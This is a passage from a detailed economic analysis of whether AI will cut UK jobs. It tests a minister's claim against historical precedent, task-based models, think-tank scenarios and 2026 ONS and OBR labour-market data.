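New occupations appeared, though slowly at first. Crafts cites estimates that the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from about 9 to 15 per cent of all families. Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks for workers became widespread after 1850, when railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and office work.

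The best measurement comes from the United States. In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economists David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller used an index of job titles that the US Census Bureau keeps to classify what people write on their census forms. The bureau adds new titles as they turn up, so the economists could compare successive editions to find when each title first appeared. They estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

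A new title can be an old job with a narrower description, so the figure probably overstates how much of the work was new. It also does not show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Matching the titles to the text of patents showed that new titles appeared more often in occupations where inventions improved what workers could produce, while inventions that automated workers' tasks reduced demand for those workers. The second effect has been stronger since 1980 than it was before, and the first has not grown to match, so new work does not automatically keep pace with the work that disappears.

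Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, made a more guarded version of the historical argument three months before Tomlinson did. eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'* (2025) reports that he told the BBC the industrial revolution "didn't cause mass unemployment, but it did displace people from jobs". He guessed that AI would have a similar effect, and so "we need to be prepared for that". He also worried that AI might leave fewer openings for young people to start a career, though he was less sure of this if people ended up working with AI.

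Bailey wrote his doctorate on the Lancashire cotton industry during the Napoleonic wars, when weavers' pay began to collapse. He had sounded more cheerful in 2024, when he said that "economies adapt, jobs adapt" and that he was an optimist (Hogg, 2024, *AI will not be a mass destroyer of jobs*). He later called for preparation, which is a better use of the history. Preparation is worth having whether displacement is large or small, so his later argument depends less on AI being like earlier machines.

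### Whether AI is the same sort of technology

Workers found it easier to adjust to earlier machines because the machines spread slowly and each could do only a few tasks. A weaver's daughter could become a clerk, for example, because the power loom could not keep accounts. If AI spreads quickly or can do many kinds of work, the industrial revolution is a poor guide to its effect on jobs.

The industrial revolution was slower than its name suggests. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution came in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after the patent. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of rapid labour-saving progress that badly hurt workers should look elsewhere. His conclusion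 undermines reassuring uses of the precedent as much as alarming ones, because if the change was not rapid, it can't show that economies absorb rapid shocks.

Speed matters because an occupation can shrink without redundancies only as fast as people leave it. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about a quarter of an occupation retires in a decade. An occupation that needs a quarter fewer people after ten years can therefore shrink by not recruiting, but one that needs half as many must also lose people in mid-career. Ministers have called AI an "industrial revolution in a decade", according to an opinion article in PoliticsHome. If they believe this, they should expect the kind of disruption that the original industrial revolution spread over several generations to happen in ten years.

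The question of scope goes back to Ricardo, who wrote in an 1821 letter that nobody would need labour if machines could do all the work people did. Haldane (2015), in *Labour's Share*, raised a milder form of this worry. He thought technology had enriched workers over the long run because they acquired skills that machines lacked. As machines take on more mental work, fewer such skills could remain, and he warned of large-scale unemployment or underemployment if retraining stopped working.

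Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the idea in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task a person can do. They rank tasks from simple to complex and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Each newly automated task pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers wages. Meanwhile, businesses invest in more machines and computers, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and raises wages. Wages can keep rising indefinitely if there are always harder tasks left for people and automation is slow enough. But if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can start falling well before then if automation outpaces investment.

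In this model everyone always has a job, because wages fall until employers want to hire every worker. It therefore predicts full employment at miserable pay, something like the situation of the handloom weavers in 1820. Britain today has a minimum wage and a benefits system, so a similar fall in the value of people's work would appear largely as unemployment. Korinek and Suh do not claim to know which case is the real one. Their model is useful because it shows that Tomlinson's second premise assumes people will keep finding tasks that machines cannot do as well and as cheaply, and will find them quickly enough.

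That assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does now. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design, video production and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At publication, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

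The projects are self-contained and end in a set of computer files, so the index does not cover dealing with difficult clients, working in a team or manual work. Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly three projects in five. But scores rose that far in only thirteen months, and the index spans many kinds of work. Unlike the weavers, a graphic designer who loses commissions to AI and retrains in data analysis may find the same system already doing that work.

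One reply is that businesses will adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it. The Tony Blair Institute expects displacement to rise only gradually for this reason. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an economist whose book *The Technology Trap* treats Engels' pause as a warning about AI, gave MPs some of the reasons for slow adoption in July 2026 (transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that factories reorganised craftsmen's work until simpler machines could do it, rather than using machines that copied the craftsmen's movements, and that this kind of reorganisation takes time. He added that new companies can avoid the delay by building their work around AI from the start, and can take business from older ones that have not reorganised.

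Slow adoption is probably the strongest reason to expect that employment will not collapse in the next few years. This government would find that argument awkward to rely on, because Reeves wants faster adoption, which would leave workers less time to adjust.

Frey also suggested that customers will still prefer people for some services. He is happy to use a self-service checkout, but when he has dinner with his wife he does not want to sit in "a giant vending machine". Several of the fastest-growing occupations in Deloitte's figures, such as fitness instructors and beauticians, depend on this preference. Frey told the MPs that there was no good data on where people prefer to be served by other people, and the preference would have to hold despite a large difference in price.

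The remaining reply is that machines still do some work badly. Frey said that AI had so far affected jobs only in pockets such as translation and coding, and that people would be needed for some time to check its output because it makes mistakes. But checking work usually takes less time than doing it, so a firm that keeps people to check AI's output may still need fewer of them.

Frey expects AI to affect manual trades as well as desk work, which is usually assumed to be the main area affected. He told the MPs that when someone repairs a boiler with advice from an AI system, the heating engineer loses that piece of work, even though the engineer has not been replaced.

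## How workers displaced by AI would find other jobs

Only the last of Tomlinson's three grounds described how displaced workers would find work. Nation.Cymru quotes him as saying that keeping the benefits of AI in Britain "means there's more opportunity" for the three people a company no longer hires. Presumably someone spends or invests the gains in Britain, which creates jobs for those three people.

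A small productivity gain from AI across the whole workforce is enough to cut a year's recruitment that far. If a company with 100 staff usually replaces the ten who leave each year, it needs a gain of only about 3 per cent to recruit seven instead.

On a more demanding reading, seven people now do work that used to take ten, and each produces 43 per cent more than before. That gain is large by the standards of existing research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of single-task studies in which AI usually raised productivity by 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces and by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled settings. At 15 to 30 per cent, the work of ten people would still take about eight or nine. But AI has kept improving, and the demanding reading tests the minister's claim better because it leaves three people who need other jobs.

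### Displacement, savings and new tasks

Economists usually analyse the question with a model from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the model, production is a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Settling an insurance claim, for instance, involves reading the form, checking the policy, talking to the customer, deciding what to pay and writing a letter.

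Suppose AI takes over the form and the letter. This is the displacement effect, and it reduces the share of the insurer's income that goes to wages. Settling a claim now costs less, so the insurer can sell cheaper policies, and its customers can buy more insurance or more of something else. This raises demand for the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. New tasks may also emerge that people do better than machines, such as investigating claims that fraudsters have faked with AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement.

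The number of jobs in the whole economy follows from an identity:

jobs = national income × labour's share of it ÷ average pay

Suppose AI cuts labour's share of national income from 60 to 57 per cent, a fall of one-twentieth. For the number of jobs to stay the same, national income has to be about 5.3 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, new tasks have to restore labour's share, average pay has to be 5 per cent lower, or some combination of these has to happen. The handloom weavers stayed in work by accepting lower pay.

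The OBR assumes that AI will add at most about 1 per cent to output over five years. If nothing else changed and pay stayed where it would have been without AI, labour's share of output could fall only from 60 to 59.4 per cent before the number of jobs started to drop.

In the model, the effects don't necessarily balance. AI that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces is particularly bad for employment, because it displaces them but saves little money for anyone to spend. In that respect, a very good AI system is better for jobs than a mediocre one, at least until it can also do the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

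New tasks could also appear too slowly to replace the work lost to AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models rapid adoption, and in that model labour's share of income holds up only if new tasks appear faster than AI displaces people from old ones. New tasks have roughly kept pace with displacement over long periods in the past. But they require training, regulation and reorganised workplaces, which tend to change more slowly than the technology.

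### When the company hires ten after all

If seven people can do the work of ten, some of the other three may not need to find new jobs, because cheaper products attract more customers. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) explains that in a competitive market where labour is the only cost, a product's price equals the wage divided by output per worker. In this example, the price falls by 30%.

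How much more customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, here called e. If e is 1, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 1 per cent, and if e is 0, sales don't change at all. Sales are therefore multiplied by 0.7^(−e), while each unit needs 0.7 as much labour, so

workers needed = 10 × 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 10 × 0.7^(1−e)

Tomlinson said "six or seven", so the table gives both.

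| Elasticity of demand (e) | Workers needed if seven can do the work of ten | Workers needed if six can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 12.0 | 12.9 |

If the elasticity is above 1, the sector ends up with more workers, and better AI leads to more hiring. Bessen concludes that faster technical change does not by itself destroy jobs faster.

Which row applies depends on how much unmet demand there is. Many people who need a lawyer cannot afford one, so more of them might hire one if legal work became cheaper. But a company needs only one payroll run a month, however cheap it becomes. Demand also tends to become less elastic as prices fall and people get most of what they want. Bessen roughly estimates that in the United States, the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to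 0.15 in 2007. Automation created jobs in both industries for decades and then began to remove them.

The formula favours Tomlinson's claim in several ways. First, it treats AI as free. The Tony Blair Institute assumed in its main scenario that AI costs about 70 per cent less than the labour it replaces. Doing the work of three people would then cost nine-tenths of one wage, and the price would fall to 0.79 rather than 0.7. The elasticity would have to be about 1.5, not 1, before the sector needed ten workers again.

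Most companies also pay for rent, materials and energy. If wages are half of total costs and AI is free, a 30 per cent saving on labour lowers the price by 15 per cent, and the elasticity has to be about 2.2 for the company to employ ten people again. A company with little competition may not lower its price at all, in which case it employs seven people whatever the elasticity, and its owners keep the savings.

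Some changes would support the minister's claim instead. AI may also improve a service or make a new one possible, and either would raise demand even without a fall in price. A single company can usually gain customers more easily than its sector can, because it can take them from rivals. It might well hire all ten people, though some of those jobs would replace jobs at those rivals.

If AI does all of the work, extra demand creates no jobs for people, however elastic that demand is. Bessen thought this would be rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations. When he wrote, AI was still very bad at much of what people do, which is less true now.

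*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for vacancies, and its break-even point is much higher. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, and by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4. AI does about a third of the work in both cases, but it fills new positions when companies can grow and replaces people in existing ones when they can't. Although these results are simulated rather than measured, they show why company growth may not be enough, since AI systems can also fill the vacancies it creates.

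### The rest of the economy

When the price of a product falls and demand for it is inelastic, customers spend less on it in total and have money left for other things. In the simple case where labour is the only cost, the money they save equals the wages of the workers no longer needed. With an elasticity of 0.5, the sector needs 8.4 workers instead of ten, and its customers save the wages of 1.6 workers. If they spend all of it on things that other people in Britain make for the same pay, that spending employs 1.6 workers elsewhere. This is the best theoretical case for Tomlinson's claim, and a good reason not to assume that every task AI takes over is a job lost for ever.

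In practice, some of the money goes on imports, rent, savings and the AI itself. The three people who were not hired also have less to spend in the meantime, which their would-be employer has no reason to consider. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* treats this as the central danger of rapid adoption, because when many companies save on wages at once, they cut the incomes of their own customers. The Bank of England could respond to weak spending by lowering interest rates, but only if inflation were low enough.

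*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation because an established company can apply AI to work it already does, while a new one has to develop a product and find customers before it needs many staff. The new company's founders may do most of the work themselves at first. In the paper's model, a sudden gain in what AI can do immediately cuts the hours employers pay for by 4.6 per cent. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven years.

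If all the lost hours came from lost jobs, a workforce the size of Britain's would lose either roughly 1.6 million jobs or 85,000, depending on how quickly AI was adopted. The model gives a rough idea of how much the speed of adoption could matter, but it is not a forecast for the UK, and both authors are affiliated with micro1, an AI company. The long-run effect depends on how people use their higher incomes. If they choose to work less, hours can stay lower without anyone being unable to find a job.

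Esposito and Zhang also have evidence on where new jobs come from. In the United States between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost about a million a year. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of workers on payrolls. Part of the difference between new and existing firms arises because a firm in its first year has no jobs to cut. Even so, it is partly excusable that Tomlinson did not say where the opportunities would be, because many of the employers may not exist yet.

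Workers displaced by AI would have to compete for new jobs. In early 2026 there were about 2.6 unemployed people for each vacancy. British workers also change jobs less than many people suppose. Nuffield Foundation's *Economic change facing workers has been slowing for decades* summarises research by the Resolution Foundation and the London School of Economics, which found that slower economic change had made damaging job losses less common but had also given people fewer chances to move to better pay. If AI speeds up economic change again, damaging job losses could become more common and people could have more chances to move to better pay.

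Workers displaced by AI may lack the skills for the jobs it affects least. The Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could save 46 per cent of working time in administrative occupations and 33 per cent in sales, with the smallest savings in the skilled trades. A displaced office administrator will find other employers cutting the same work, and cannot become an electrician without lengthy training.

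Moving to another region would not help much either, because the institute found only small regional differences in exposure to AI, with London and the south-east among the most exposed. This also makes it less likely that job losses will be concentrated in particular towns, as they were in mining villages when the pits closed.

### What job losers earn afterwards

Most people who lose a job in Britain find another, but often for less money. *Don't look down* (Upward and Wright, 2017) used an annual household survey to compare people who lost jobs between 1991 and 2007 with similar people who kept theirs. The job losers' incomes fell by nearly 40 per cent at first and were still about 10 per cent lower in the long run. Lower pay accounted for four-fifths of the long-run loss, and a lower chance of having a job accounted for the rest. Benefits, self-employment and other income offset only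 15 per cent of the loss in the first year.

Upward and Wright had earlier reached a different answer with Alexander Hijzen. In *The earnings cost of business closure in the UK* (2005), the three economists found that employees whose company had disappeared generally had earnings losses for less than four or five years. Most of the loss came from time out of work, and those who found new jobs did not lose much in pay. That study used employers' records, which cannot follow people who leave employment for self-employment or early retirement, so the household survey used in the later study is probably the better guide to what happens to a person's income.

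If AI harms displaced workers mainly through time out of work, Tomlinson's claim that it will not reduce jobs overall will not come true for several years. If it harms them mainly through lower pay, he will be right about jobs fairly soon, but Reeves's promise that working people will be better off will fail for them.

Coal miners did far worse than the average displaced worker. *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) found that displaced British miners' wages were 40 per cent lower a year after they lost their jobs, and their earnings were 80 to 90 per cent lower. The gap suggests that many had little or no work. Their losses were still large fifteen years later. Their whole industry had collapsed, in places with few other employers, so their experience is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for office workers.

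Averages can also hide how unevenly losses are spread. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied West German workers whose firms closed between 2000 and 2005, and found that a minority with catastrophic falls in earnings accounted for much of the average loss. If the same holds in Britain, most displaced workers would find reasonable work and lose less than the average, while a few would lose far more.

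When someone loses a job, other family members make up some of the lost income. Household income in the UK still falls by 17 per cent in the first year, according to the University of Oxford's *New research shows that UK families lose nearly a fifth of income* (2025). The fall is larger than in Nordic or continental European countries, even though British families do more to make up the loss by working longer hours or taking extra jobs.

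All of this concerns people who lost a job, whereas Tomlinson's three were never hired. Young people may recover more easily. Nuffield Foundation's *COVID-19 crisis has caused the biggest annual employment fall for older workers* reports Resolution Foundation figures on people who returned to work after being unemployed in the pandemic. Typical hourly pay was 9.5 per cent lower than before for older workers and 4 per cent lower for those aged 25 to 49, but 5.1 per cent higher for those aged 18 to 24. However, young people's pay normally rises quickly, and the figures leave out everyone who had not found work. They also come from a slump that ended when shops and restaurants reopened. If AI permanently takes over junior work, entry-level jobs may not return in the same way.

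### Keeping the benefits in Britain

Tomlinson warns about benefits "flowing to other countries" without distinguishing between two kinds of gain. People gain from using AI, as when a British accountant does more work in a day and her clients pay less. The companies that develop the models, make the chips and run the data centres gain from owning it. A country can get much of the first kind of gain without much of the second, as Britain did with personal computers.

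The Tony Blair Institute's 70 per cent figure gives a rough idea of how the wage savings are split between the company and its AI supplier. Suppose the three people would each have cost £30,000 a year. The company saves £90,000 in wages, pays £27,000 for AI, and has £63,000 left for lower prices, higher pay or profit. Even if the £27,000 all goes to an American supplier, most of the gain stays with the company and its customers. So foreign ownership weakens the minister's argument but doesn't defeat it.

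The Treasury's claim would be weaker if AI suppliers could charge whatever they liked. A company with no alternative would pay almost £90,000 for software that saves it £90,000, and so would keep almost none of the saving. Competition between suppliers keeps the price down, and it matters more to Britain's share of the benefits than any supplier's nationality. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is meant to give Britain a little more ownership of the technology, but it is small compared with what the largest American companies spend.

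The stronger part of Tomlinson's argument is about competition. Suppose foreign rivals use AI to cut their prices by 30 per cent and a British exporter does not. If the elasticity of demand with respect to relative price is 3, the exporter keeps about a third of its sales (0.7³, or 0.34) and needs only three or four of every ten workers. If it had adopted AI too, it would have kept its customers and needed at least seven, so refusing AI eliminates more jobs than using it. The elasticity is invented, but British finance, law and software companies do compete abroad, and something like this could well happen to them.

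The argument does not fully support Tomlinson's conclusion. Dentists and local councils do not lose customers to cheaper rivals abroad, so in much of the economy slower adoption would mean some lost productivity but would not send jobs overseas. For exporters, the argument justifies keeping up with competitors, but not being the fastest in the G7. It also shows only that Britain would have fewer jobs if it held back while others went ahead. Even if Britain kept up, it could still have fewer jobs than if AI had never been invented.

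Gains that stay in Britain may also never reach the three workers. The Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan told The House magazine, in an article on PoliticsHome, that companies replacing staff with AI would pay far less National Insurance. He suggested charging them an equivalent amount for each AI agent doing work people used to do. He said Tomlinson had dismissed the idea because robots are not employees. There are good objections to such a tax, including the difficulty of counting AI agents. But without some way of sharing the gains, the minister is relying on companies and their customers to spend them on other people's labour.

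### Estimates for the UK

In November 2024, the Tony Blair Institute estimated how AI could affect employment in the UK. It used a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to estimate how much time AI could save on nearly 20,000 work tasks, and combined the results with data on British jobs. It found that full adoption would save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equal to the work of about 6 million people. In its main scenario, employers use a quarter of the saved time to cut jobs, displacing 1.5 million workers, and the rest to produce more.

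| Scenario | Jobs displaced in total | Most in one year | Delay before new tasks appear | Peak rise in unemployment | Gain in GDP by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind (thought most likely) | 1.5 million | About 100,000 | 5 years | 340,000, in 2040 | 11% |
| Jet stream | 1.5 million | 137,000 | 3 years | 290,000, in 2035 | 14% |
| Whirlwind | 3 million | 274,000 | 10 years | 1.5 million, around 2040 | 14% |
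| Breeze | 0.8 million | About 60,000 | 10 years | 400,000, in the late 2040s | 5% |

AI is equally capable and spreads equally fast in the jet stream and whirlwind scenarios. Unemployment rises five times as much in the whirlwind scenario because employers cut more jobs and new work takes ten years to appear instead of three. The institute considered the whirlwind scenario unlikely, though it gives the same ten-year delay for earlier waves of technology.

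The estimates for the five years Tomlinson was talking about are small. In the main scenario, AI adds about 30,000 to unemployment by 2030, and in the worst case 180,000. Either would be a net loss of jobs, so the estimates don't strictly support his claim, but the main one is small enough that most people would accept treating it as roughly no change.

The model relies most on assumptions for its reassuring result, that unemployment eventually comes back down. This happens in every scenario because the institute assumed that new tasks would arrive after a set number of years. It also assumed that each 1 per cent rise in productivity would raise demand for labour by 0.57 per cent a year later, a figure from a 2019 study of how employment responds to economic growth. Growth normally leads to hiring because companies need more people to produce more, but it might lead to less hiring if it comes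 from companies needing fewer people.

The assumption that employers would cut only a quarter of the jobs they could is doubtful for a similar reason. The institute based it partly on past recessions, when firms often kept staff because they expected to need them again. An employer that has handed the work to AI does not expect to need them again. The institute also left out AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people, which it thought was probably decades away. That was a common view in 2024, but AI's progress on freelance projects since then has made it less safe to plan around.

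Later estimates are more pessimistic, but they don't replace the institute's model. In a question listed on Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords mentioned estimates on 25 February 2026 of net employment losses of around 8 per cent, and asked the government to test a scenario in which displacement outpaces job creation. Eight per cent of everyone in work would be about 2.7 million people, but the member did not give a period or say which workers the estimates covered. The OBR published its displacement scenario six days later.

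The institute compared its yearly totals with the 450,000 redundancies in an ordinary year, which include only people who had jobs. In the simulation from *Displacement Is Endogenous*, with an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for 60 per cent of the fall in employment and layoffs for the other 40. If British employers behaved the same way, redundancies could stay close to normal while people like Tomlinson's three went without work.

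## What UK jobs data and studies show so far

In October 2026, the OBR judged from tax records that UK employment was weak because fewer people were starting jobs, not because more were leaving them. AI could be one cause, but sales were also poor and staff became more expensive while AI was spreading.

Several studies have tried to separate these causes. Most find weaker hiring in the firms and occupations where AI can do the most work. None shows whether Britain has fewer jobs than it would without AI.

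### Employment since March

The headline figures have moved in Tomlinson's favour since his interview.

| | Published March 2026 | Published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate, ages 16 to 64 | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Vacancies | 721,000 | 690,000 |

Unemployment rose from 3.6 per cent in 2022 to 5.2 per cent at the end of 2025. It then fell to 4.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.6 per cent between July and September, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), which also reports that employment rose by 155,000. By then there were roughly 2.4 unemployed people for each vacancy, down from 2.6 in early 2026.

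Employers' tax returns show 84,000 fewer payrolled employees in May to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to the ONS. Over the same period, the number of employees in the Labour Force Survey rose by 111,000, even though the two sources are meant to count almost the same people.

Better measurement, which had already made the March figures harder to interpret, is part of the explanation. The ONS has been improving the survey since January 2024 and added interviewers from March 2025. Suppose a town has 1,000 employees in both years, but the survey estimates 970 in the first year and 980 in the second because interviewers have got better at finding workers. Published employment rises by ten although actual employment has not changed. The survey's national total of 29.8 million employees is still below the 30.2 million in the tax records, which is consistent with this explanation.

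The November figures have a related problem, because some of the improvement probably comes from a change in who answered the survey. People take part for a limited time before others replace them, and this time those leaving had lower employment and higher unemployment than those joining.

Tax returns leave out the self-employed, but there is little sign that self-employment made up the difference. The ONS count of jobs, which relies mainly on surveys of businesses, rose by 60,000 in the year to June 2026, while the number of self-employed jobs within it fell slightly. In recent years the ONS has revised that count down each time it checked the figures against a larger survey, and the next check is due in December.

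The number of employees has probably fallen by about 0.3 per cent in a year. That is a small fall, but the OBR expects about 320,000 more adults each year, and employment has to rise by roughly 190,000 a year to keep the same share of adults in work. EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026) gives the latest monthly figures, with a provisional estimate of 34,000 fewer employees on payrolls in October and vacancies at their lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic.

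The decline has not been continuous. The Resolution Foundation (2026) reported in the spring that the number of jobs had risen for three months running, which its principal economist called a "surprisingly sprightly" start to the year. The think tank makes its own employment estimates from tax records and other data. In *Policy makers need to focus on forgotten driver of Britain’s jobs downturn* (2025), it attributed the whole fall in employment, over both one year and five years, to higher unemployment. The fall therefore mostly reflected people who were still looking for work, rather than people who had retired or given up looking.

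Young people have gained least. About a million were not in education, employment or training in the autumn of 2026, the most since 2013, according to Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) for the Learning and Work Institute, a research charity. Hospitality and retail, where many people get their first job, lost 140,000 jobs over the year. That is more than the total fall in payrolled employees over the year to the summer, so the rest of the economy probably added a few jobs. AI is unlikely to explain losses on that scale in these two industries, because software does not yet do much of the work of serving meals or stacking shelves.

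### How much businesses use AI

The ONS has asked businesses about AI since September 2023, when about 10 per cent used it. The OBR's figures of 15 per cent in September 2024 and 30 per cent in September 2026 come from the same survey. The share was 23 per cent in the 2025 edition of the ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* and 25 per cent in the January 2026 edition. Adoption has grown by five to eight percentage points a year, which is quick for a business technology but shows no sudden jump.

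Other surveys give much higher numbers. In one survey of senior executives, 71 per cent of those in the UK said their firm used some form of AI. The ONS thinks the difference comes partly from whether a survey asks about specific technologies or the whole firm, and partly from the size of firm it covers. In the ONS's own survey, 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026. Among workers, 55 per cent said they used it for work or education. A survey of workers may count an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot as an AI user even if a business survey counts her employer as a non-user.

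Only 10 per cent of AI-using businesses with ten or more staff said they used it extensively, or about one in thirty of all businesses that size. The average AI-using business had 1.6 kinds of AI technology, up from 1.4 in 2023. If AI had already removed a large number of British jobs, most of the losses would have had to be in a small number of firms, or in firms that described their own use as modest.

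### Productivity in the industries that use AI

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should rise fastest where firms use AI most. The OBR found some sign of this in computing and professional services since late 2024, though growth in output per worker also sped up in hotels and restaurants. The pattern differs over a longer period. The table shows annual growth in output per worker, and its middle column combines two periods that the OBR reports separately.

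| Industry | 2016 to 2019 | Early 2022 to mid-2026 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | −2.3% | 0.3% |
| Administrative and support services | 1.2% | 1.2% | −1.3% |
| Education | 1.8% | −1.1% | −1.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | −0.9% | 3.2% |
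| Construction | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Output per worker in professional services fell by 0.8 per cent a year between early 2022 and autumn 2024, so some of the fast growth since then may just be recovery. Over the two periods together, output per worker grew more slowly than before the pandemic in both professional services and information and communication. It grew faster in construction, where only 13 per cent of businesses use AI, compared with 58 per cent in information and communication.

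Administrative services should be among the clearest cases of AI raising productivity, since much of the work is clerical, but output per worker there has been falling. (The industry also includes cleaners and security guards, which makes the comparison less reliable.) None of this rules out an effect from AI. The systems available in 2022 and 2023 were weak, so a late acceleration in computing and professional services is roughly what an optimist would have predicted. But eighteen months of volatile data is too little to show whether the acceleration is an effect of AI or a rebound.

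In December, the accountancy firm EY (2026) raised its forecast for UK growth in 2026 to 1.6 per cent and attributed 53 per cent of that growth to sectors that are rapidly adopting AI. These sectors may have been growing quickly anyway, as information and communication was, so the figure does not show that AI is causing half of the UK's growth. A sector's output can also grow while its workforce shrinks.

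### What employers report

In June 2026, 63 per cent of businesses that use AI to improve their operations told the ONS that it had not changed their headcount. Six per cent said AI had reduced their headcount and 1 per cent said it had increased it.

If 35 per cent of businesses use AI and 6 per cent of those have cut staff because of it, about one business in fifty has done so. If those businesses are of average size and each cut a tenth of its workforce, the loss comes to about 60,000 jobs, before counting any gains elsewhere. This estimate is rough because the one-tenth is a guess and the survey counts firms rather than workers, so a bank that cuts thousands of jobs counts the same as a workshop that cuts two.

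The share of firms reporting job cuts may be rising slowly. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, put it at 4 per cent of AI-using firms in an earlier round of the ONS survey. The groups of firms compared differ slightly, so the increase from 4 to 6 per cent may not be real. Among firms planning to adopt AI, 7 per cent expected cuts. The post also reports that a growing share of job adverts on Indeed ask for AI skills. That would be an early example of the new tasks that make up for displacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

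Employers expect AI to have larger effects in future. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees instead expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent.

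The executives expect about half of the productivity gain to go into extra output and half into a smaller workforce. The Tony Blair Institute had assumed that only a quarter of the time saved by AI would go into job cuts. If the 0.7 per cent reduction applied to everyone at work in Britain, there would be about 240,000 fewer jobs by early 2029. But the figure is an average over four countries and leaves out firms that don't exist yet. Most of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, as Curtice (2026) noted in *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?*, a summary for the Resolution Foundation. The foundation's research director co-wrote the original paper.

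Smaller companies report even less change. The British Chambers of Commerce, a business lobby group, found that 54 per cent of firms used AI in early 2026, up from 35 per cent a year before. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of the small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86 per cent said job roles had stayed the same.

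That average combines firms with very different rates of job cuts. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Etheridge and Morais) analysed the Chambers' survey answers from nearly 700 firms. Most users relied on general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and only 3 per cent of firms using nothing else had cut staff because of AI. About one firm in ten had installed a system built for its own operations, and roughly a fifth of those had cut staff.

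This may be the most worrying British result for the Treasury. If custom systems cause the cuts, then the numbers elsewhere are low because AI use is still shallow, and the deeper adoption that Reeves wants would bring more cuts. But the plan to cut staff may have come first, because a company that already intends to shrink has an unusually good reason to pay for a custom system. About seventy firms had such systems, so the one-fifth is only around fourteen companies. Finding out which explanation is right would take a survey that followed the same firms over several years.

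### The 8 per cent figure

In February, a member of the House of Lords mentioned a net employment loss of around 8 per cent. The figure probably comes from a survey that the investment bank Morgan Stanley published in January. The bank asked companies that had used AI for at least a year how it had changed their headcount over twelve months. The survey covered five industries, and British companies reported a net loss of 8 per cent of jobs.

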